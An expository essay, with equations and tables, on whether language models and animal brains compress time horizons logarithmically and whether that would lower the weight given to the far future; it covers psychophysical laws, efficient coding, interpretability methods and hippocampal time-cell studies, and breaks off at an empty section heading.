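# Whether neural networks compress long time horizons logarithmically, and what that implies for the weight given to the far future

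## What does it mean for a network to compress time logarithmically?

A representation compresses time logarithmically when equal ratios of duration take up equal distances in it, so 1 year is as far from 10 years as 10 is from 100. Psychologists have argued since the nineteenth century over whether people perceive weight, brightness and other quantities this way, and researchers now look for the same pattern in artificial neural networks. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) gave seven language models prompts with time horizons from one day to 500 years. A time horizon is how far in the future an outcome lies, or how far ahead someone should look when judging a decision. Along one direction in the models' internal activity, the position of each horizon roughly matched the logarithm of its length in days. This raises the question of whether a system that represents the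 future this way gives distant consequences less weight when it plans.

Suppose an agent compares four projects whose effects occur in 1, 10, 100 and 110 years, and we mark those times on two metre-long rulers, one linear and one logarithmic. Both rulers run from 1 year at the left end to 110 years at the right.

| Effect due in | Position on linear ruler | Logarithm (base 10) | Position on logarithmic ruler |
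|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 cm | 0 | 0 cm |
| 10 years | 8.3 cm | 1 | 49.0 cm |
| 100 years | 90.8 cm | 2 | 98.0 cm |
| 110 years | 100 cm | 2.041 | 100 cm |

The decade between 100 and 110 years gets 9.2 cm on the linear ruler and 2 cm on the logarithmic one. A decade that starts at year 1 would get 51 cm on the logarithmic ruler, about 25 times as much. (A pure logarithm also has no place for the present, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Anyone who uses one has to pick a smallest delay, or take the logarithm of 1 + t.)

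Logarithmic compression alone, as shown in the last column, does not imply that the agent can hardly tell 100 years from 110, or that it hardly cares about either.

### Weber, Fechner and Stevens

The German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber reported in 1834 that people's ability to tell two intensities apart depends on the ratio between them. His former student Gustav Fechner turned this into a formula, Weber's law:

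$$\Delta S = wS$$

Here $S$ is the size of the stimulus, $\Delta S$ is the smallest difference a person can notice, and the constant $w$ is the Weber fraction. In an example from the Psychonomic Society's *Keeping track of time*, a person who can just notice a 5 g change from 100 g can just notice a 50 g change from 1 kg, so the Weber fraction is 0.05 in both cases.

As an illustration with horizons, an observer with a Weber fraction of 0.2 notices the difference between 10 years and 12, but needs 120 years to notice a difference from 100, and so can't tell 100 from 110. An observer with a fraction of 0.05 needs only 105 years, and so can tell them apart. Weber's law is approximate, for time as for other quantities. In an experiment described in the same article, Simon Grondin and colleagues had people count silently to a beat and found that the fraction rose with the length of the interval,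 especially beyond 1.2 seconds. Findings about intervals this short may not apply to centuries.

Fechner's route to a logarithmic scale starts by counting noticeable steps. With a Weber fraction of 0.2, each step multiplies the horizon by 1.2. It takes 12.6 steps to get from 1 year to 10, another 12.6 to get from 10 to 100, and about half a step to get from 100 to 110. In general the number of steps from a starting point $S_0$ is $\ln(S/S_0)/\ln(1+w)$. So far this is arithmetic. Fechner then added an assumption, that every just noticeable step feels equally large, and this turns the count into a scale of felt magnitude $\psi$:

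$$\psi = m\,\ln(S/S_0)$$

with $m$ a constant. Algom (2021), in *The Weber–Fechner Law*, argues that people should stop running the two laws together, and the argument matters here. Weber's law contains only physical quantities, with no term for what anyone feels. One can keep it and swap Fechner's assumption for one that the psychologist Gösta Ekman proposed, on which the felt step grows in proportion to the sensation: $\Delta\psi = n\psi$. Dividing this by Weber's law gives $d\psi/(n\psi) = dS/(wS)$, and integrating gives $\psi \propto S^{n/w}$, which is a power law. The same thresholds have produced a different scale. The logarithm doesn't need Weber's law either: Daniel Bernoulli had derived one for the value of money in 1738, with no thresholds in the derivation.

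S. S. Stevens argued for a power law in the 1950s, after asking people to put numbers on how intense a stimulus seemed. In his formula, $\psi \propto S^{\beta}$, $S$ is the intensity of the stimulus, $\psi$ is its perceived intensity, and the exponent $\beta$ sets how compressed the scale is. An exponent of 1 gives a linear scale. As the exponent falls towards 0, the scale approaches a logarithm, because $(S^{\beta}-1)/\beta$ tends to $\ln S$. On this scale, the gap from 10 to 100 years is $10^{\beta}$ times as long as the gap from 1 to 10, so it is ten times as long when $\beta = 1$ and only 2% longer when $\beta = 0.01$. *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli* (Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli, 2024) reports human exponents from about 0.33 for the brightness of a small target to 3.5 for electric shocks to the fingertips. *Weber's Law in Transformer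 Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) estimates an exponent of about 0.01 for numbers inside language models, which is practically a logarithm.

### Geometry, resolution and valuation

The table above describes geometry, which is how the representations of different horizons are arranged relative to one another. Resolution is how reliably an observer or a later part of a network can tell two nearby horizons apart, given the noise in their representations. Valuation is how much an outcome counts in a choice, depending on when it occurs.

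Zhou and colleagues show why nobody can read geometry off resolution. Write $\mu(s)$ for the average internal response to a stimulus $s$, and $\sigma(s)$ for the spread of responses around that average. Sensitivity to a small change is then

$$D(s) = \frac{|\mu'(s)|}{\sigma(s)}$$

(This $D$ has nothing to do with discounting.) A logarithmic response with constant noise satisfies Weber's law, since $\mu'(s)$ is $1/s$ and $\sigma$ is constant. A linear response also satisfies it if the noise grows in proportion to $s$. With a noise level of 0.2, horizons of 100 and 110 years lie 0.48 standard deviations apart for the logarithmic response and 0.5 apart for the linear one, measuring the linear system's noise at 100 years. An experimenter who saw only the errors would have trouble telling which system had made them. Zhou and colleagues find infinitely many such pairs, because for any smoothly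 rising response there is a noise pattern that yields the same sensitivity.

Research on human timing has run into this ambiguity. In *Psychometric functions for temporal discrimination*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2026) fitted curves to 45 sets of judgements about the durations of sounds and found that plain duration gave a better fit than log duration in only 7. They do not take this as evidence that people's internal clock is logarithmic. Earlier attempts to settle that question gave mixed results, partly because people convert physical time into an internal quantity and then convert it back to answer, which hides the form of the conversion.

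Researchers can record an artificial network's activations directly, but these are not simple to interpret. Each horizon appears as a vector with thousands of entries, and logarithmic distances between such vectors do not mean that the network stores a single number equal to log t, a caveat Cacioli makes about the language-model results. It is also less clear what counts as noise, because the same prompt produces the same activations every time, apart from small numerical effects. The relevant scatter has to come from elsewhere, for instance from differences between the activations for "in a century" in a question about pensions and in a question about bridges.

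Written horizons also raise a problem similar to the one Algom describes for written numbers. Any young child can tell 3 from 4 without error, and a reported Weber fraction of 8% for natural numbers would absurdly imply that 216 is the nearest number anyone can distinguish from 200. A language model likewise receives "100 years" and "110 years" as different text, so the exact information is present in its input even if later processing blurs the difference.

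A person with a logarithmic ruler of time can convert its marks back into years. If they can read the ruler to the nearest thousandth, a mark of 2.041 converts to 110 years, correct to within a couple of months. If they can read it only to the nearest tenth, 100 and 110 years both round to 2.0, so they can't tell the two apart, even though the ruler's spacing is the same. In either case, they can still value a life saved in 110 years as much as a life saved next year.

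Valuation needs its own function. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, write the value of a reward $r$ at delay $t$ as a weight times the reward, and their agent picks the option with the larger product. With the weight written as a discount function $D(t)$, relative to the same outcome now, the two standard forms are

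$$D(t) = \delta^{t} \quad \text{(exponential, with } \delta \le 1\text{)}, \qquad D(t) = \frac{1}{1+kt} \quad \text{(hyperbolic)}.$$

Berns, Laibson and Loewenstein (2007), in *Intertemporal Choice*, describe hyperbolic discount functions more generally as inversely proportional to delay. Someone who represents time linearly but discounts exponentially at 3% a year gives an effect in 100 years a weight of 0.052 and an effect in 110 years a weight of 0.039. The far future gets very little weight in this person's decisions, even though their representation of time is neither compressed nor blurred.

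### Looking inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one. In Llama-3-8B, one of the models in Cacioli's study, that vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result to it rather than overwriting it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that this is why people call the running vector the "residual stream", a view that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Information added at layer 5 can therefore still be present at layer 20, whether or not any layer in between used it.

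A linear probe is a weighted sum of the entries in that vector, with weights fitted to predict some property, such as the horizon in the prompt. A probe that works on new prompts shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. A good fit is also easy to get when a probe has many more weights than values to match. Cacioli's probe had 4,096 weights for 26 magnitudes and matched them perfectly at every layer, so the fit couldn't help to choose a layer. A probe trained to output log t will, if it fits well, give logarithmically spaced outputs however the underlying vectors are spaced. Gupta and Shenk avoided this problem by training their probes only to separate short horizons from long ones, then looking at where ten intermediate and extreme horizons fell along the resulting direction.

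Activation patching tests whether a model's internal activations affect its answer. Researchers run the model once on a prompt about an effect in 1 year and once on the same prompt with 100 years, copy the activation at some layer and token from the second run into the first, and check whether the answer changes. If it does, the copied activation is enough to change the output in that setting, but it may carry more than the time horizon. In the part of a small Qwen model where Rios-Sialer and colleagues located temporal preference, they could also decode an unrelated variable, the reliability of a chain of reasoning, with about 95% accuracy. Failed patches are harder to interpret. Cacioli used a variant that shifts activations along one direction instead of copying them whole, and tried it first on comparisons of plain digits. The two models already got 97.6% and 99.4% of those right, which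 left almost no room for the intervention to show an effect. Even on a harder task, shifting activations along one direction could miss the model's use of magnitude if that use is nonlinear or spread over several directions.

Steering adds a chosen vector, scaled by a strength multiplier, to the residual stream while the model runs. In the same Qwen model, Rios-Sialer and colleagues raised the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one about 3.4-fold by steering at layer 22 with a strength of 50. At a strength of 60, text quality deteriorated. These results show that steering can change what the model writes, but not that the model relies on the same direction when it isn't steered, and strong steering may produce activations that no ordinary prompt would. Temporal preference was easiest to read with a probe at layer 26, while steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, so the layer where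 a property is easiest to read isn't necessarily the one where changing it has the most effect.

### From compressed time to the far future

The argument that compression makes an agent neglect the far future has three steps. The first goes from compressed geometry to less precise distinctions between distant times, the second from less precise distinctions to different choices, and the third from different choices to a different weight on distant outcomes. Each step needs its own premise.

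Compression causes blur only if the noise stays roughly constant along the compressed scale. If the noise shrinks as fast as the spacing does, 100 and 110 years remain as easy to separate as 10 and 20. Blur changes choices only if the part of the network that determines the choice depends on the blurred representation. A model that takes "110" from the prompt and does the arithmetic would avoid the blur.

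The last step, from compression to neglect of the far future, seems the least secure. An agent that cannot distinguish 100 years from 110 will treat the two alike, and might accept a ten-year delay for no compensation, but it could still give both outcomes full weight. Compression leads to neglect only if the weight an outcome gets depends on its compressed distance in time. Even then, if weight falls with that distance, compression may increase the weight given to the far future, because on a logarithmic scale the 100-year mark is only twice as far from the 1-year mark as the 10-year mark is, while on a linear scale it is eleven times as far.

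## Why would a learning system use a logarithmic scale?

The usual answer is efficient coding, the theory that sensory systems use their limited capacity to carry as much information as possible about what they normally encounter. Small quantities come up more often than large ones, so a system with limited capacity should devote most of it to small quantities. If the frequencies follow one particular pattern, the best scale is exactly logarithmic. Cacioli proposes that this is why language models, which learn from human text, space numbers and durations as they do.

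### The efficient-coding argument

Suppose a system has 30 internal levels for recording any horizon between 1 and 1,000 years. A level that almost never comes up is close to wasted, so the levels carry the most information when each comes up equally often. The boundaries between levels must therefore cut all the horizons the system meets into 30 equal shares. If $p(u)$ is the relative frequency of horizon $u$, the position of a horizon $s$ on this scale, from 0 to 1, is the share of encounters with horizons no longer than $s$:

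$$F(s) = \int_1^s p(u)\,du$$

If frequency is proportional to $1/s$, every tenfold range has the same total frequency, so the ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 years get ten levels each, and $F(s) = \ln s/\ln 1000$. That puts 10 years at 0.33 and 100 years at 0.67. If every horizon were equally frequent, $F$ would be linear, and the range from 1 to 10 years would get about a quarter of one level. The rule allocates levels by how often a horizon occurs, regardless of how much is at stake at that horizon.

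The classic biological case is Simon Laughlin's 1981 work on the fly's visual system. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2012), in *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations*, derive the rule for a population of noisy neurons, each of which responds most to its own preferred value. The population has a budget of $N$ neurons and an average of $R$ spikes per second. Two things can vary along the scale: how densely the neurons crowd around a value, $d(s)$, and how strongly they fire, $g(s)$. Precision at $s$, measured as Fisher information, is roughly proportional to $d(s)^2 g(s)$. To carry the most information, the population should maximise

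$$\int p(s)\,\log\!\big(d(s)^2 g(s)\big)\,ds \quad \text{subject to} \quad \int d(s)\,ds = N, \quad \int p(s)\,g(s)\,ds = R.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives $2p/d = \lambda$ for some constant $\lambda$, so $d(s) = N p(s)$. Doing the same for $g$ gives a constant, $R$. The smallest difference the population can detect is proportional to $1/(d\sqrt{g})$, and therefore to $1/p$. If $p \propto 1/s$, the density of neurons falls as $1/s$, position along the population is $\log s$, and the smallest detectable difference grows in proportion to $s$, which is Weber's law. Logarithmic geometry and Weber-like resolution occur together here because firing strength is constant along the scale. *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (2016) also treats Weber's law as something this kind of optimisation might explain.

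If the aim is instead to tell values apart with the smallest average squared error, the population should minimise $\int p/(d^2 g)\,ds$, which gives $d \propto \sqrt{p}$ and $g \propto 1/\sqrt{p}$. For the same $1/s$ frequencies, position then grows as $\sqrt{s}$, which puts 10 years only 7% of the way from 1 to 1,000. A 20% error is one year at a horizon of 5 years and 100 years at a horizon of 500. Squaring makes the second error count 10,000 times as much, so the best population keeps more room for long horizons even though they are rare. This aim gives logarithmic spacing if frequency falls as $1/s^2$, but the detectable difference then grows as $\sqrt{s}$ rather than in proportion to $s$, as Weber's law requires.

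In people, the precision of number perception seems to depend on both how often different numbers occur and what the task is. *Endogenous precision of the number sense* describes an experiment in which 36 people estimated how many dots had appeared on a screen for half a second. Estimates of a 60-dot display had a standard deviation of 4.2 when the number of dots ranged from 50 to 70, and 8.4 when it ranged from 30 to 90. In a second task, people picked the series of numbers with the higher average, and imprecision again grew with the range, but at a different rate. These results concern resolution, which people adjusted within one experiment, and don't show whether a lifetime of seeing mostly small numbers produces a logarithmic geometry.

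### Do the frequencies in text fit?

Cacioli extracted 6.05 million integers between 1 and 1,000 from 500,000 web documents and found that frequency fell as $n^{-0.773}$. If $p \propto s^{-a}$ with $a$ different from 1, the information-maximising position of a value $s$ between 1 and 1,000 is

$$F(s) = \frac{s^{1-a}-1}{1000^{1-a}-1}$$

This is a power law with exponent $1 - a$, or about 0.23 for the web count. It puts 10 at 0.18 and 100 at 0.49, while a logarithmic scale would put them at 0.33 and 0.67. Cacioli measured an exponent of about 0.01 inside the models. Under this derivation, that would require frequencies that fall as $n^{-0.99}$.

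Cacioli replies that the mismatch is harmless, because the theory gives approximately logarithmic compression for any $a$ from 0.5 to 1.5. The table shows where the number 10 would fall for several values of $a$, including 2.05, which comes from books.

| Frequency falls as | Position of 10 if the aim is information | Position of 10 if the aim is discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| constant (no fall) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
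| $n^{-0.5}$ | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| $n^{-0.77}$ (web count) | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| $n^{-1}$ | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| $n^{-1.5}$ | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| $n^{-2.05}$ (books, extended to 1,000) | 0.91 | 0.35 |

The predicted position of 10 moves from 0.07 at 0.5 to 0.71 at 1.5. All these scales are compressed relative to a linear one, so the argument explains why a model would compress numbers, but not why the compression should be so close to a logarithm.

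Cacioli suggests two reasons why models might compress more than brains do: they have no metabolic limits, and numbers have to share the model's vectors with every other kind of information. Neither reason explains the extra compression within this theory, because in Ganguli and Simoncelli's solution the size of the budget multiplies the whole result without changing the shape of the scale, which depends on the frequencies and the aim. The aim is also uncertain for a language model, because it is trained to predict the next token, which is neither of the aims in the table.

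The frequencies depend a good deal on the text counted. In *The compositional nature of number concepts*, Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025) counted the numbers from 1 to 99 in Google's database of books in six languages. In English, their frequency fell as $n^{-2.05}$, with peaks at round numbers. The information-maximising rule would then compress numbers far more than a logarithm does, while the discrimination rule would give almost exactly a logarithm. Someone free to choose both the corpus and the aim can therefore get the scale they want. Source code lies in between, with the blog Shape of Code reporting exponents of about 1.3 to 1.4, and 1.7 for Smalltalk.

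Part of the difference between web pages and books may come from the range, since most of the integers up to 1,000 are above 99. Spelling could matter too. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, analysed 1.7 million numbers and found that writers mostly spell out 1 to 9, so counting only numbers written in digits would miss many of the most common ones. But Pajot and colleagues got a very similar profile from digits. A single exponent also may not describe the web count well. Cacioli found leading digits within one or two percentage points of Benford's law, which predicts that 30% of numbers begin with 1, whereas a pure power law with exponent 0.77 gives about 26%.

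Counting integers is also wrong for time horizons, because "1 day" and "1 century" both count as the number 1. The efficient-coding argument depends on how often text mentions a delay of a given length, in whatever unit, which Cacioli's count doesn't measure. If writers mention centuries much less often than a $1/t$ pattern implies, the efficient-coding scale would compress the far future more than a logarithm does.

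### Other reasons for compression

A logarithmic scale also follows, whatever the frequencies, if what matters is relative error. An error of one year is large for a two-year project but trivial for a building that will stand for a century. To keep the relative error constant, the width of each level must be a fixed fraction of $s$, so the density of levels goes as $1/s$ and position as $\log s$. *A framework for Bayesian optimality of psychophysical laws* finds logarithmic and related scales optimal for this aim. This explanation would fit a measured exponent of 0.01 much better than the web count does. But Howard and Shankar (2016), in *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world*, object that such accounts assume a relative error measure without explaining why anyone should want one. The problem is greater for a language model, because its training loss depends on the probability it gave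 to the correct next token, not on how far the wrong numbers were from the right one. Any pressure towards relative accuracy would have to come indirectly, from how the later text uses the numbers.

Howard and Shankar instead assume nothing about the scale on which the world varies. They consider a row of receptors that sample an unknown function along a line, and require each receptor to share as much information with the next one as with the one before. Each gap should then be a fixed multiple, $1 + c$, of the previous gap. Even spacing ($c = 0$) also satisfies this condition, but with a larger multiple the receptors convey about as much information about slowly varying functions as about fast ones. To keep that true at the finest scale, the row has to begin with $1/c$ evenly spaced receptors, much like the densely packed centre of the retina.

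With $c = 0.1$ and a smallest gap of one month, ten evenly spaced receptors cover the first ten months. About 50 more reach 100 years, and another 24 reach 1,000 years. Monthly spacing over the full 1,000 years would take 12,000. The evenly spaced section also gives the present a place on the scale, which a pure logarithm does not. Howard and Shankar think the argument should hold for time as well as vision, though the evidence they cite from time cells, neurons that fire at particular delays after an event, is only qualitative. The argument suits an animal that may wander into an unfamiliar environment better than it suits a language model, which learns from a fixed body of text and so has less need to handle unfamiliar statistics.

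A more mundane explanation is that units of time are themselves spaced roughly logarithmically. As Woodin and colleagues point out, people switch units to keep numbers small, and say "10 minutes" instead of "600 seconds". In the series day, week, month, year, decade and century, each unit is about four to twelve times as long as the one before. A model that only put these words in order at even steps would therefore appear to have a roughly logarithmic scale of time, even if it had no representation of duration. Cacioli found some evidence that unit words matter. In the models, "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" are further apart than different durations in the same unit. But units can't explain the compression of plain numbers, so they are at most a second cause that applies to durations.

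Models may also copy a compression that is already in human writing. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied three embedding models, which are networks that turn text into vectors for comparing meanings. They found that the models arranged the calendar years from 1525 to 2524 non-linearly, and concluded that the training text itself has this structure. However, embedding models are trained networks too and could have added the compression themselves, which weakens the inference. Calendar years also differ from delays, and Woodin and colleagues found that recent years are especially frequent in English.

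If the copying explanation is right, human psychology may have shaped how often numbers appear in text. Pajot and colleagues recount a 1992 argument that notation, sampling and the environment could not fully account for how often people use each number, so the mind's organisation of number, including Weber's law, had to be one of the causes. A model could still learn a compressed scale from such text, but it would then be circular to use the same text to explain why people compress numbers. Pajot and colleagues' own model does not require a compressed number sense. It builds every number from 1 by addition and multiplication, and makes numbers with simpler constructions more frequent. With three adjustable parameters, it accounts for 83% of the variance in log frequency, although it misses the peaks at multiples of ten.

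Cacioli describes the evidence for the efficient-coding explanation as correlational and says a causal test would require training models on altered distributions, which the study did not attempt. If three otherwise identical models were trained on text in which number frequencies were flat, fell as $1/n$ or fell as $1/n^2$, the derivation implies that information-maximising codes would put 10 at about 0.01, 0.33 and 0.90 of the way from 1 to 1,000, respectively. If relative error were responsible instead, 10 would stay near 0.33 in all three models.

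## What do recordings from brains show?

The most direct evidence for a logarithmic scale of time in a brain comes from rats running on a treadmill for eight seconds. During a delay like this, time cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, fire one after another. The part of the delay in which a cell fires is called its time field. The cells fire in much the same order on every trial, so an observer can estimate how long ago the delay began by seeing which cells are firing.

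Earlier studies had found that fewer cells fire late in a delay, and that those cells fire over a longer period. That pattern implies some kind of compression. Cao, Bladon and colleagues (2022), in *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed*, tested whether the compression is logarithmic.

### Time cells in rats

On each trial, one of four rats explored an object for three seconds, ran on the treadmill for eight, and then chose between two scented pots. The object indicated which pot held food, so the rat had to remember it throughout the delay. The rats chose correctly 70–80% of the time. Of the 625 neurons the team recorded, 159 passed the standard tests for time cells. The team dropped 14 that peaked too close to the start or end of the delay and 14 that fired on too few trials, which left 131.

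If cells are spaced logarithmically, their density should fall as $1/t$. For neighbouring fields to overlap equally throughout, the fields should also widen in proportion to $t$.

Field width is awkward to measure, because researchers usually average a cell's firing over many trials. A cell that fires briefly at 5 seconds on one trial and at 7 on the next will look like a cell with one broad field. If late cells shift about more than early ones, the averages will widen with delay even though no single field does. Cao and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model with three levels. On trial $i$, each spike comes either from a steady background or from a bell-shaped field with centre $\mu_i$ and width $\sigma_w$. The centre shifts from trial to trial around the cell's typical peak time $M$, and the peak times of the whole population follow a power law:

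$$\mu_i \sim N(M, \sigma_t^2), \qquad P(M) \propto M^{-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the cells are spread evenly over ordinary time, and with $\alpha = 1$ evenly over log time.

The shifts were large. In 93 of the 131 cells, the trial-to-trial variation $\sigma_t$ exceeded the field width $\sigma_w$. But width within a trial still grew by about 0.14 seconds for each extra second of delay, with no sign of a curve. Delay accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in width across cells.

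The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.92, with a 95% credible interval from 0.73 to 1.11. An even spread over ordinary time would put four times as many cells between 4 and 8 seconds as between 1 and 2, while a logarithmic spread would put equal numbers in each. An $\alpha$ of 0.92 puts 12% more cells in the later range, with a credible interval from 14% fewer to 45% more. The spacing is therefore close to logarithmic, although a mild power law would also fit. The rats moved around more in the first two seconds, but this doesn't seem to explain the result, because Cao and colleagues found the same compression when they separately analysed cells that peaked before two seconds and cells that peaked after.

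### The Laplace account

Marc Howard, who co-wrote the rat study, and several colleagues have a theory of how the brain builds this timeline. It starts from temporal context cells, which researchers have found in the entorhinal cortex, a region that provides much of the hippocampus's input. These cells all respond soon after an event, and their firing then fades exponentially, at a different rate for each cell. A cell with rate $s$ fires in proportion to $e^{-st}$ when the event is $t$ seconds old. After 1 second, a cell with a rate of 1 per second has faded to 37% of its peak, and a cell with a rate of 0.1 per second to 90%. After 10 seconds, the fast cell is almost silent and the slow one is at 37%. The more slowly a cell fades, therefore, the older the moments it helps to tell apart.

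If $f(t)$ describes what happened $t$ seconds ago, a population with many rates holds

$$F(s) = \int_0^\infty f(t)\,e^{-st}\,dt,$$

which is the Laplace transform of the past. A Laplace transform has an inverse, so the original timeline is recoverable in principle. *Learning temporal relationships between symbols with Laplace Neural Manifolds* identifies time cells with an approximate inverse. In the version that Shankar and Howard first proposed, later cells compare context cells with neighbouring rates, which amounts to differentiating $F(s)$ some number of times, $k$. For a single event $t$ seconds ago, the result after rescaling is

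$$\frac{s\,(st)^k e^{-st}}{k!}$$

As time passes after the event, this quantity rises, peaks at $t = k/s$ and falls again, much as a time cell's activity does. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{k+1}/s$, a fixed fraction of the peak time, so fields widen in proportion to delay whatever rates the context cells have. The peaks are logarithmically spaced only if those rates form a geometric series.

The narrow fields in the rat data are a problem for this version. A width of 0.14 times the delay requires $k$ to be about 50, and taking differences 50 times would greatly amplify any noise in the context cells. The brain may compute the inverse in some other way. According to *Intrinsic persistent firing in CA1 encodes elapsed time across behaviorally relevant scales*, nobody has settled the more basic question of how neurons keep track of time long after a stimulus has ended, or whether this takes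 a network or only the properties of single cells.

### Telling a logarithmic scale from a noisy linear one

Long before anyone recorded time cells, psychologists knew that errors in timing grow in proportion to the interval. If an animal's responses to a 10-second interval have a standard deviation of 1 second, the standard deviation for a 20-second interval will be about 2 seconds. This pattern, called scalar variability, is Weber's law applied to timing. Researchers have found it in animals from mice to humans, though *A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time* (2013) notes that the proportional relation holds only within a limited range.

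As with Weber's law in general, the errors alone can't distinguish a logarithmic scale with constant noise from a linear scale with proportional noise. Scalar expectancy theory, the classic theory of animal timing, uses a linear clock in which a pacemaker emits pulses and an accumulator counts them. The animal responds when the ratio of the current count to a remembered one crosses a threshold.

A linear clock's error doesn't automatically grow in proportion to the interval being timed. If a clock adds up 100 independent one-second intervals, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, the total has a standard deviation of 1 second. Scalar variability, meaning proportional growth in error, would require 10 seconds. Zeki and Balcı (2019), in *A Simplified Model of Communication Between Time Cells*, produced proportional growth by simulating a chain of cells in which inhibition builds up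 as the chain advances, so each cell takes longer to fire than the one before and its timing is less predictable. Oprisan, Buhusi and Buhusi (2018), in *A Population-Based Model of the Temporal Memory in the Hippocampus*, spaced their simulated time cells evenly over ordinary time and made only the widths of the cells' responses proportional to delay. Their model's overall response was still about three times as broad for a 30-second interval as for a 10-second one.

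The widening of time fields is also compatible with both scales, since Oprisan and colleagues built it into a model with a linear timeline. Counting cells does distinguish the scales, because the even spacing in that model corresponds to $\alpha = 0$, about five standard deviations from the rat estimate.

A complete answer also requires knowing how noisy the cells' timing is. The most relevant measurement in the rat study is how much a cell's field shifts from trial to trial. If noise is constant on the logarithmic scale, this shift should keep growing in proportion to elapsed time. In the fitted curve, it grew until about 4 seconds and then shrank. Cao and colleagues warn that the end of the delay may have cut off the largest shifts among late cells, so the later part of the curve is hard to interpret.

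### Neurons tuned to number

For numbers, the evidence comes from the shape of individual neurons' responses. Andreas Nieder and Earl Miller recorded from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember how many dots they had seen. Many neurons fired most for one preferred number and less for numbers further away. A neuron that prefers 4 would fire equally for 2 and 6 if its response were symmetric on a linear axis, however broad its tuning. If the response were symmetric on a logarithmic axis, the neuron would fire equally for 2 and 8, and more for 6 than for 2.

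In 2003 Nieder and Miller reported that neurons' responses to numbers had a longer tail towards large numbers when plotted on a linear axis, and were more symmetric on a compressed one. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene took this as evidence for a logarithmic mental number line with the same amount of noise everywhere. On such a line, one tuning width fits every number, whereas on a linear one the width has to differ for each number.

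Nieder and Miller themselves drew a less specific conclusion, that the compression they found would fit either Fechner's logarithm or Stevens's power law. These are hard to tell apart over a handful of dots. Between 1 and 5, a logarithm puts the number 2 at 43% of the way along, and a cube root, which is one example of a power law, puts it at 37%. Between 1 and 30, the difference is larger, with 2 at 20% and 12%. Nieder later tested neurons over that wider range, and *Magnitude Codes for Cross-Modal Working Memory in the Primate Frontal Association Cortex* shows one that responded most strongly to 6.

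*Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* describes number neurons in humans and crows that are similar to those in monkeys, with tuning that broadens as the preferred number grows. Other neurons have no preferred number and fire more, or less, as the number of dots increases. These are much less informative about whether the scale is linear or logarithmic. In *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, 31 of 57 neurons behaved this way, and for 28 of them firing varied significantly with both number and its logarithm. Among neurons whose firing rose with number, the average correlation was 0.86 for the linear scale and 0.82 for the logarithmic one. Among those whose firing fell, the correlation was stronger for the logarithmic scale, at −0.82 against −0.73.

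Cao and colleagues found that fields symmetric in log time fitted time cells slightly worse than fields symmetric in ordinary time. The case for a logarithmic scale in time cells therefore depends on where the cells peak, while for number neurons it depends on the shape of each cell's response.

### Seconds into the future

The time cells described so far all track how long ago something happened, but some recordings suggest a similar arrangement for upcoming events. Cao, Bright and Howard (2024), in *Ramping cells in the rodent medial prefrontal cortex encode time*, reanalysed recordings from gerbils that had to run for as long as an interval they had just experienced, between 3 and 7.5 seconds. They found 331 cells whose activity peaked at the start of the run and then faded, and 391 whose activity ramped up exponentially towards its end. The cells in each group changed at a continuous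 range of rates, as the Laplace account predicts for time elapsed and time remaining. Affan, Bright and colleagues (2025), in *Ramping dynamics in the frontal cortex unfold over multiple timescales*, found neurons that ramped at many different speeds in mice waiting two seconds to lick a spout. Estimates of the time based on these neurons became more precise as the movement approached.

A ramp before an event does not have to be a prediction of it. *Intrinsic timing, not temporal prediction, underlies ramping dynamics* describes mice that passively received repeated sights and sounds. Their neurons ramped too, but as a continuing response to the last stimulus, with no sign that they were anticipating the next. The mice in Affan's data always waited two seconds, so a cell that counted up from the start would look the same as one that counted down to the end. The varied intervals in the gerbil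 task make that confusion less likely. Even there, the cells match only the transform of the future. Daniels (2024) presents cells that would fire in sequence as an expected event approaches, the counterpart of time cells, as a hypothesis. (Dopamine neurons, which respond to expected reward, also seem to differ in how far ahead they look.)

People's judgements about upcoming events also suggest compression. In *Scanning a compressed ordered representation of the future* (Tiganj, Singh and colleagues, 2021), participants saw a repeating sequence of 13 consonants, one every 1.4 seconds, with a random jump one time in ten. Occasionally two letters appeared side by side, and the participant chose the one due sooner. The correct letter was one to five steps ahead, so at most about seven seconds away.

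Response time depended on how far ahead the nearer letter was, not on the other letter, as expected if people search forward from the present and stop at the first match. Each doubling of the distance added about 0.34 seconds, and a logarithm fitted better than a straight line in both experiments. When people instead judged which of two letters they had seen more recently, each doubling added about 0.22 seconds.

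Tiganj and colleagues reject a linear increase in response time, which is what a steady letter-by-letter search through the sequence would produce. They do not claim to have identified the exact form of the compression, and they cannot separate time from order because the letters came at a fixed pace. Their inference also assumes that people search at a constant speed along the internal scale. A search that sped up along a linear scale would give the same response times. The errors don't fit a simple account of blur, because people made more mistakes about letters further ahead but were not reliably worse when the two letters were closer together.

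### Months and years

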